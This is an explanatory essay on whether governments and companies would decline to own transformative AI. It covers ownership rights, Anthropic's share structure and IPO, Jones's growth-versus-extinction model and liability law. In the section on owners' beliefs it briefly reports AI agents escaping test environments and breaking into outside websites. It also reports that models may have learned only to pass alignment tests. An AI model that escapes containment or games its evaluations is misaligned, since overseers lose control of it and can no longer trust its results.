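# Would governments and companies decline to own transformative AI because it is too dangerous?

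## What it would mean to decline to own transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Most people who write about its arrival assume that governments and companies will want it and race to get it. A smaller number expect that its likely owners would see such a powerful technology as more of a hazard than a prize, and would leave it unbuilt, hand it to somebody else or share it.

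Much of AI policy depends on whether likely owners would decline transformative AI voluntarily. If they would, the usual fears about a race (rushed safety work, sabotage between states, a company more powerful than its government) become somewhat less pressing, and the useful task is to make declining easier, for instance by developing ways to check that a rival has stopped. If they would not, a government that relied on their caution could have no rules in force when the first such system arrived.

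### What there is to own

The core of an AI system is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Copying the weights is easy and takes nothing away from the original holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) notes that intellectual property in general has this feature, since one person's use does not prevent any number of others from using it. Unlike a state that surrenders a tonne of plutonium, a company that surrenders its weights may still have a copy, and so may anyone who stole one.

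Compute, meaning the chips and the processing done on them, is scarce and expensive, and model owners often rent it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Whoever rents out the chips can therefore have real power over a model they don't own.

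A laboratory's staff also know how to choose the data, keep a long training run going, and repair it when it fails. An employer can use contracts to restrict how they use that knowledge, but engineers who leave take it with them. Even if a laboratory erased its disks, it would still employ people who could recreate what was on them.

Owning transformative AI means having several powers at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats private ownership as a bundle of rights that varies from case to case. It divides ordinary title to a physical object into the freedom to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others use it, and a power to transfer the title. Some theorists insist that ownership is instead one substantial relation between a person and a thing, and that talk of bundles obscures it. Many who accept the bundle view rank the right to exclude highest,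 while others put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how people use the thing. The bundle view is more useful for AI because a party can have some of the powers without the others. These are the powers to hold a system, run it, exclude others from it, profit from it and sell it, and they come with liability for the harm it does.

Anthropic's shares separate control from profit in such a way that no single holder has full ownership of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of stock in the company's filing. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide but no right to profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which elects a majority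 of the board and also earns nothing. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares, which earn what ordinary shares earn but have no votes except where the law requires them. The public can buy Class A shares, which earn profits and which together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote.

An owner can therefore give up much of the bundle of rights without removing the danger, because harm comes from somebody holding and running the system. A company that renounces profit may have less reason to take risks with its model, but it still has the weights on its servers. A government can also take away many of an owner's rights while leaving the title in place. The encyclopedia gives the example of a building in a historic district, whose owner may use it as a shop, home or hotel but may not knock it down. With enough rules like this, the owner in effect becomes a steward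 of decisions that society has made.

### Four outcomes under one description

Someone who says that governments or companies "won't own" transformative AI could have any of four outcomes in mind.

In the plainest case, nobody builds transformative AI, or whoever has built it destroys it and nobody builds it again. Only this outcome is full restraint, where actors who could have the technology decide not to, and no one ends up with it.

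In a quite different outcome, the state owns transformative AI and bars companies from owning it, much as American atomic energy law once did with nuclear material. Shareholders who lose the asset may feel this proves the technology was too dangerous to own, but a rival country would see that a government with an army still owns it.

Several states might instead own the system together through a joint agency. Philosophers of property distinguish collective property, where a community decides together how to use a resource, from common property, which is open to any member, like a park. Joint ownership by states would be collective, while publishing a model's weights for anyone to download comes closer to common property. People describe both as "sharing" AI, but only joint ownership would let an agency refuse dangerous users.

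Finally, an owner may keep the system but not release it, or not use it at all. A company that trains a model and withholds it because it judges the model too dangerous to sell gives up revenue but keeps the weights. It could reverse that decision within months, and the weights remain a target for theft.

Evidence for one of these outcomes is often poor evidence for another. A company that delays a product shows how it judges the risks of release, but little about whether it would rather not have the product. A government that seized a laboratory would show that it feared the technology in private hands, and probably also that it wanted the technology.

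### Where the expectation comes from

No single author has fully set out the expectation that governments and companies would decline to own transformative AI because it is too dangerous. Readers have to piece it together from related arguments, most of which are about what people should do rather than what they will do.

The best-known proposal to give up dangerous technologies is by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in an essay for Wired (2000). Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including the intelligent machines that he thought might be possible by 2030. He thought these technologies were distinctively dangerous because they could replicate themselves, so one accident or malicious release could keep spreading. He rejected the solutions that others had proposed. He argued that moving into space would leave most people behind,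 and that the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields, he thought, would come too late and be at least as dangerous to build as the thing they were meant to stop. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's evidence that a country could do this was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, alone and without preconditions. As Joy tells it, the United States reasoned that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so rogue states or terrorists would end up with them, and that it would be more secure if it did not pursue them. This is the essay's closest example of the expectation that a powerful state would decline a powerful technology because it judged that having it would make it less safe. Joy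 used the same word, relinquishment, for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan from just after the Second World War under which states would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency. That plan proposed joint ownership rather than giving the technology up.

Joy did not predict that relinquishment would happen. He thought people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", and he saw two obstacles that the nuclear age had faced in milder form. The first was that companies, not government laboratories, were developing the new technologies, for profit. The second was that it is harder to verify that someone has given up a technology the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and in these fields the resemblance is close. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that the developments were inevitable and that the sensible response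 was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Later writers have turned Joy's recommendation into proposals for law. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a web page defending a ban on research towards AI smarter than humans, argues that governments already have the power to prohibit dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that one more prohibition would add little to that power. Such proposals give little support to the expectation that governments and companies would decline to own transformative AI, because people who thought the likely owners would abstain unprompted would have less need of a ban.

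The opposing assumption is that developers are in a race. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* presents an unusually stark version of this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of mental work. According to the essay, a race can end in only four ways once it has begun: an agreement or an outside force stops it; one party wins and then stops the others; the racers destroy one another's capacity to race; or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. In this account, no racer can stop alone, because each believes the others would rush ahead. The essay argues against building such systems but expects fear of rivals to outweigh fear of the technology.

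One step in the essay's argument could still help the other side. According to the essay, no existing institution could house the development of such an AI without inviting immediate attack, because rivals would reason that the AI was either out of control and a threat to everyone, or under control and a threat to them. If that is true, owning it is dangerous in a way that even a selfish owner has to care about.

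### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments suggest what would have to be true for governments and companies to decline ownership because of the danger.

1. Owners see the danger. Some plainly do, at least on paper. Anthropic's share filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same document, thought that the company was playing the danger down to sound like a normal business.

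2. The danger costs them. A risk that falls on strangers will not deter an owner who is indifferent to strangers. Joy's Wired essay cites an argument by David Forrest about nanotechnology: if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, none could cover the loss of the biosphere, so in theory none would ever begin. The weak point is "had to pay", since no company can pay out more than it has.

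3. Abstaining makes them safer. It is possible to see a danger, to be fully exposed to it, and still to be no better off for staying out, if the disaster would arrive anyway from somebody else's laboratory. AI also differs from a plague weapon in that it earns money and may help to defend its owner.

4. Rivals abstain too, or the owner can trust that they will. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company on its own account, but will slow the pace of its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors that it would lose to competitors unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

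5. An institution exists to carry the decision out. Somebody has to verify a halt, or take custody of what owners give up. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, reported in October that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. A body that writes rules for owners is some way from one that could relieve them of ownership.

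Needing to meet all five conditions makes it less likely that governments and companies would decline to own transformative AI. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. The figures are only an illustration, and the conditions are surely not independent, since one frightening accident could make owners see the danger, feel its harm and build an institution within the same year. Some cases also do not need all five. If a technology makes its owner less safe whatever anyone else does, as Joy believed of biological weapons, it does not matter whether rivals abstain. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is that sort of technology, or one that is dangerous to own but more dangerous to lack when others have it.

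### Who owns the strongest models in December 2026

In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, come from China and are some months behind. Once the weights are published, no owner can recall them. The three American companies are also less independent of one another than their separate products suggest. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, pointed out in March that the large technology companies had built up big but non-controlling stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to hedge their own AI work.

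So far investors have been buying stakes in AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion. Anthropic's stock opened 34 percent above the offer price, and for a while the company was worth more than $2 trillion. This happened despite public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

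People who expect governments and companies to decline ownership can fairly reply that they mean systems more dangerous than those now on sale, so enthusiasm in 2026 does not refute them. The buyers also took on very little of what ownership involves, since they can lose no more than they paid for their shares and, according to the filing, would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

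## How much danger an owner would accept

The easiest case to analyse has a single owner and no rivals, so the system is built only if this owner goes ahead. Real owners have rivals, which usually gives them a further reason to go ahead. If a lone owner would accept the danger, then owners with rivals probably would too. The lone owner's choice depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and on how likely it would have to be to outweigh what they stand to gain.

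### What owners believe about the danger

The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that AI might kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity, as with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

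All three kept building. The sentence did not commit them to stop, since a developer can say that building carefully mitigates the risk. The signatures are also weak evidence of how large the signatories thought the risk was, because someone who put it at 1 percent and someone who put it at 30 percent could both have signed honestly.

Amodei explained his position in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. This argument only applies if there are other companies to influence, so it would give a lone owner no reason to build.

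Some people inside the companies do give numbers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent over the next decade. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI more capable than people would obey its creators, but that the risk from current models was low. A year earlier, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had said that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned, meaning that they behaved much as their developers intended, but that he remained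 very worried about later ones.

Some sceptics object more to the terms of the discussion than to any particular number. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, called talk of "rogue" AI an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other important issues, but accepted that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside websites. Moody gives no probability of extinction. The article appeared under the joking label "Pascal's-AI-wager", after the argument that when the stakes are infinite, even a small chance should decide what a person does.

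Outside reviewers have mostly looked at current models, where the disagreement is smaller. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July, rating the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of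 the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

The reassurance an owner can take from that review weakens with each more capable model. In November, after seeing much more of the company's private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain how to put it together.

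Nobody can reliably measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

On balance, such wide disagreement weakens the expectation that owners would decline. An owner can sincerely hold a low estimate that no critic can prove wrong. People with the highest estimates may also leave, as Coxon did, and those more comfortable with the risk then make the decisions. A very cautious owner might instead refuse to build until somebody can put a firm upper limit on the danger. An owner's choice depends partly on how much risk they would accept if they knew its size, and economists have tried to work that out.

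### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, became interested in developers who acknowledge, as he told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that AI could matter more than electricity and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The decision-maker in its model is a planner who wants the greatest total well-being for everyone and has no competitors, so the model fits the lone owner well.

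The planner chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at rate g and carries a chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

Well-being, or utility, is a function u(c) of consumption, and death counts as zero. The planner multiplies the chance of survival by the utility that survivors would enjoy, and looks for the T that makes the product as large as possible. One more year of AI is worth having as long as the extra growth is worth more than the extra risk. The planner therefore stops when

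u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here u′(c) is the additional utility from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and the right side is the growth the AI delivers per unit of risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life at about 6 for the United States today. A typical estimate of the value of a 40-year-old American's life is around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000.

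That value rises as people get richer, because they have a better life to lose and another dollar adds less to their well-being. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches an upper limit.

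Jones assumed that AI would produce growth of 10 percent a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years. With a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, his planner makes these choices:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

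If the annual chance of extinction is 2 percent, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ, because the growth per unit of risk is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. With logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent therefore cuts the planner's use of the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones admits that both percentages are "completely made up". Informed people disagree about the real risk by much more than a factor of two, so two owners with identical values could reach opposite decisions.

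### A single gamble

The same reasoning is easier to follow with one yes-or-no decision and some illustrative numbers. Life today is worth 6 units of utility, death is worth zero, and AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 50 if it didn't kill them. If the probability of extinction is p, the gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − p) times the new utility is greater than 6, which means p must be below 1 − 6/(new utility).

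With logarithmic utility, life after AI is worth 6 + ln 50, or about 9.9 units, so the owner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/(6 + ln 50), or about 39 percent. With risk aversion of 2, utility cannot exceed 7 units, and multiplying consumption by 50 raises it to 6.98. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 6/6.98, or about 14 percent.

The second owner would accept little more risk for larger gains in consumption. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 14.0 to 14.3 percent. Doubling consumption would already justify a risk of 7.7 percent, more than half of the most this owner would ever accept for the sake of wealth.

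Jones's own limits are lower, because he accounts for people getting richer without AI. In a fuller version of his model, the planner faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. For a planner with risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption at once, half the 14.3 percent in the simple gamble. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, the limit is 4.9 percent. With risk aversion of 3, the limits are 2.6 and 1.9 percent.

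A planner with almost logarithmic utility (Jones uses a γ of 1.01) would accept a 35 percent chance of extinction for fast growth and a 93 percent chance for infinite consumption. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that a large economic literature focuses on values above 1.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is above both of Jones's limits for a planner with risk aversion of 2, which gives some support to the expectation that owners would decline. A lone owner with ordinary risk aversion who believed that estimate should decline if AI offered nothing except more consumption.

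### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

AI might also cure diseases, and in the model this matters far more than money. Jones supposed that AI would cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10 percent growth, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent for a planner with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for one with risk aversion of 3.

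The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so a lower death rate can make up for some risk of extinction. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and by another 1 percent for deaths. If well-being stays constant, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times one year's well-being. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. Trading a certain 50 for a chance of 67 is reasonable if the risk of extinction is at most 25 percent, even if nobody gets richer.

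A planner who cares more about future generations might accept either more or less risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. That figure depends on a discount rate so low that the future with AI becomes almost infinitely valuable. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles lifespans and the planner doesn't discount at all, Jones gets 50 percent. Even that is well above Hubinger's 10 percent, so an owner who expects AI to extend life greatly could take the danger fully seriously and still build the AI.

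The limits are too high for two reasons, as Jones partly acknowledges. He treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. A web essay for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a pause to the planner's options. The original calculations contained an error, found in 2025, and the corrected code shows that for some assumptions the best choice is to pause before going ahead. A lone owner has less to lose by waiting than anyone else, since nobody will overtake them, but an owner who waits for safer AI still intends to own it.

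### Whose life and whose gain

Jones's model assumes a collective, utilitarian decision, which *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) identifies as a big assumption. The person who decides will not be a planner adding up everyone's well-being. But selfishness alone would not change the choice of someone with average consumption and average prospects, because population size multiplies the gains and losses equally and so drops out of Jones's equation. The heads of AI companies and governments differ from the planner mainly because their circumstances are unusual.

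The likely owners are richer than average, and Jones observes that rich people should be much less willing to take such gambles. If the owner in the earlier illustration started with 100 times average consumption and had a risk aversion of 2, multiplying that consumption by 50 would justify a risk of only about 0.14 percent, or one in 700, because the owner's utility would already be close to its ceiling. With logarithmic utility, the same gain would still justify a risk of 27 percent.

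If wealthy founders thought like the more risk-averse of these owners, they would stop building even if the risk were a tiny fraction of what Hubinger describes. They have not stopped, perhaps because they think the risk is far lower than he does, or hope for much longer lives. They may believe that somebody else would build the system anyway, a reason that a lone owner wouldn't have. Or they may want something other than consumption, such as power over the most important technology in the world or credit for having built it. These may not lose their appeal the way additional income does, so an economic model of consumption would understate how much risk an owner would accept to get them.

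The risk a person would accept also depends on age. Suppose that AI would add 25 years to everybody's life. Counting only expected years of life, a leader with 25 years left could accept a risk of death of up to 50 percent, while a child with 80 years left, who is also subject to the leader's decision, should accept no more than about 24 percent.

In disasters short of extinction, the owner may also escape much of the harm and avoid paying for much of it. However, leaders have personal losses to fear. A planner weighing the interests of all humanity would count an accident that killed a few hundred people as a small loss, but a chief executive could lose the company over it, or a minister their career, and either might go to prison. Much of the benefit from AI would meanwhile go to strangers. A leader who weighs the risk this way might turn it down when the planner would take it.

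Recent behaviour gives this reply some support. Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But slowing training is much less drastic than giving up the models, and fear of ruin is a limited reason to give them up. It makes leaders careful about accidents that people could trace back to them, but it adds little to the fear of extinction, because nobody would be left to blame them. Stopping can also be ruinous. Anthropic has future compute leases to pay for and would be in serious financial trouble if it gave up its most valuable product. Its leaders would be certain to feel that loss, and soon.

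## Liability and insurance as reasons for companies to stay out

Liability law lets victims sue a company for the harm it does them, so even a company that cares little about strangers may avoid harming them to protect its own money. If the damages from a possible AI disaster were large enough, and the company expected to pay them, it would have a selfish reason not to own transformative AI.

### How danger becomes a cost

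Suppose a system earns $400 million a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Its expected damages, the harm multiplied by its probability, are $500 million a year. A company liable for all of the harm would lose an average of $100 million a year, so it would do better without the system.

Insurance turns a rare and enormous loss into a regular bill. An insurer covering the whole $50 billion would have to charge at least $500 million a year, plus something for its own costs and its uncertainty about the odds. Managers may take that premium more seriously than the threat of a lawsuit that might never come, because they would have to pay it this year.

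Danger can also raise the cost of capital, which is the return investors demand. An investor with a 1 percent chance each year of losing the whole investment would want roughly one extra percentage point of return to compensate, which is small compared with what people hope to earn from AI. The risk of extinction might not add even that, because extinction would wipe out the investor's other holdings too, so it gives them no reason to prefer another company's shares. Despite the warnings in its prospectus, Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had proposed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

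### When the harm is bigger than the company

Expected damages only deter a company that can pay them. Suppose the company in the example is worth $10 billion. It would go bankrupt after paying that much, and its victims would go without the other $40 billion because shareholders don't have to cover it. The company's expected loss is therefore 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. It can expect to gain $300 million a year from the system, even though the system's expected harm exceeds its earnings.

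Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. The prospect of a worse disaster does not make the company more careful. If the possible harm rose from $50 billion to $5 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be $100 million.

A judgment-proof company also has too little reason to spend money on safety. In the example, a precaution that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $50 million, so the company would not pay $100 million for it. It also would not choose to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would cover compensation that it could otherwise avoid paying.

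### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

American companies once held back from a dangerous technology, nuclear power, because of liability. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly over nuclear material and let private industry take part, but uncertainty about liability slowed companies' entry, according to the Department of Energy (2021). In 1956, Time reported that industry had committed more than $150 million to five atomic power plants, but that no private plant was under construction and the big obstacle was the lack of liability insurance.

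Francis McCune, a vice president of General Electric, which wanted to sell reactors, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that liability was "the gravest problem now facing the atomic energy business". He accepted that private enterprise exists to take risks, but did not consider this an ordinary one. Other industry spokesmen warned Congress that companies would leave the field unless legislation limited their liability.

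Reactor owners wanted at least $50 million of liability cover, more than any single insurer could provide, so in 1956 insurers formed three pools to share the risk. Even the pools could offer only about $60 million for one reactor.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* explains that the Act required companies that built nuclear facilities to carry a limited amount of private insurance, and that the federal government promised to pay for damage beyond that, up to a cap. For a large reactor, private insurance covered the first $60 million and the government covered the next $500 million. Nobody owed victims anything for damage above $560 million. The government had agreed to cover its nuclear contractors' liabilities since the Manhattan Project in the early 1940s.

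The Act protected suppliers as well as owners, partly because a small company selling valves or pumps could never have paid for a reactor accident. Critics such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that it also shielded General Electric and Westinghouse, which had plenty of money.

Congress meant the Act to last ten years but kept extending it. *Accidents and Bookies*, a law journal article on a later challenge to the Act, reports that in 1966 Congress also made operators liable regardless of fault, so that victims of a serious accident would not have to prove negligence.

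Private ownership followed, and by 1978 companies were running 63 nuclear plants and the industry was carrying much more of the risk itself. After an accident, private insurance would pay the first $140 million. The plants' owners would then contribute $5 million for each plant, or $315 million in all, leaving $105 million for the government. The cap was still $560 million. *Accidents and Bookies* cites an official forecast that a major accident at even a small plant would do $1.7 billion of damage, so victims would have received about a third of what they had lost. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). According to the summary of the case, the Act was meant to protect the public and to encourage the nuclear industry.

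Nuclear power is the strongest precedent for expecting companies to decline transformative AI. Companies had permission to own a dangerous technology and had set money aside, but they still held off because they might have to pay for an accident. However, they never argued that nuclear power was too dangerous for anybody to own. They asked the government to take on part of the cost of an accident, and it agreed because it wanted the industry. They may also have exaggerated their reluctance, since Congress was more likely to help if they seemed ready to give up on nuclear power.

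The Act made reactors less financially risky to own by capping what companies owe for an accident. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability*, the cap does not limit the damage companies can do.

General Electric also had more to lose than a young AI company does. A single nuclear accident could have ruined its large and profitable other businesses, and its customers could keep burning coal. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to protect. Google and Meta are building advanced AI even though they do, but nothing has yet led them to expect liability as large as General Electric feared.

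### Whether AI developers could pay

The largest AI developers could probably pay for a disaster costing $20 billion. Trout (2025) chose that figure in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, he judged it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have failed. The outcome for OpenAI and Anthropic was harder to predict, because they were losing money and would have had to persuade investors to put in more just after a disaster.

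When Trout was writing, Anthropic was valued at around $60 billion. The share sale that CBS News reported in November 2026 raised more than that in cash, so the company could now pay $20 billion and keep operating.

But the $20 billion reflects how much insurers can pay, and a disaster caused by transformative AI could cost far more. Even with a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could not pay victims that much, because its shares would collapse after a disaster it was responsible for. Victims would also compete with its other creditors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments, including cloud contracts and leases, at $750 billion. The company has warned that missing some of its payments could put it in default on other agreements and cut off its access to its computers. It could therefore lose its main source of income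 just when it needed to pay damages.

Trout was surprised to conclude that the industry's main problem was not judgment-proofness, meaning that companies lack the assets to pay for the harm they might cause. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but he argues that developers believe they are in a race for an enormous market and perhaps for the fate of humanity, and that research on rare catastrophes brings little advantage in that race.

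Many founders are probably also overconfident. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), applies a version of the winner's curse to AI. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and similarly, the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A company that thinks disaster is very unlikely expects to pay almost nothing in damages, however rich it is. Liability therefore works best on cautious companies, which may be the least likely to end up owning the most powerful systems.

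### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers will cover small AI failures but mostly exclude catastrophes. According to Trout, insurance brokers in late 2025 generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the harms AI had caused so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright breaches. Few policies mentioned AI explicitly, which left insurers room to dispute claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reported that major insurers were trying out policies written specifically for chatbot errors.

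At the same time, insurers were adding more AI exclusions to their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one incident. Trout concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

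Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company thinks a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. Its ordinary legal costs are already considerable. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) cites a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover, the rising cost of insuring the company's directors, and uncapped promises to cover some other parties' losses.

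A lack of insurance stopped private nuclear plants in 1956, but AI companies in 2026 have carried on without insurance for catastrophes. The nuclear companies had not yet built their plants, had other businesses to protect, and expected courts to hold somebody responsible for a reactor accident. AI developers already own their systems and depend on them for income. It is also less clear whether a court would blame the developer, the customer or a criminal who misused the model. An uninsured developer can keep operating, bearing the risk up to the value of its assets and leaving the rest with the public.

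### How the law is changing

Legislators could make AI more expensive to own by widening developers' liability, but so far they have done little. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. In the United States, two federal bills introduced that year took opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about those tools. Congress had not regulated the technology as of November 2026, although Democrats who had just won control of it were stressing the need to (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

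The new state laws mostly do not provide for catastrophic damages. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reported in April that Colorado's law on high-risk AI sets a penalty of $20,000 per violation and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It would take about four million violations for the penalties to equal what Anthropic raised in its share sale. xAI still sued to overturn the law. Connecticut's act of May 2026 protects whistleblowers who work on the most advanced models and regulates AI companions and hiring tools, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

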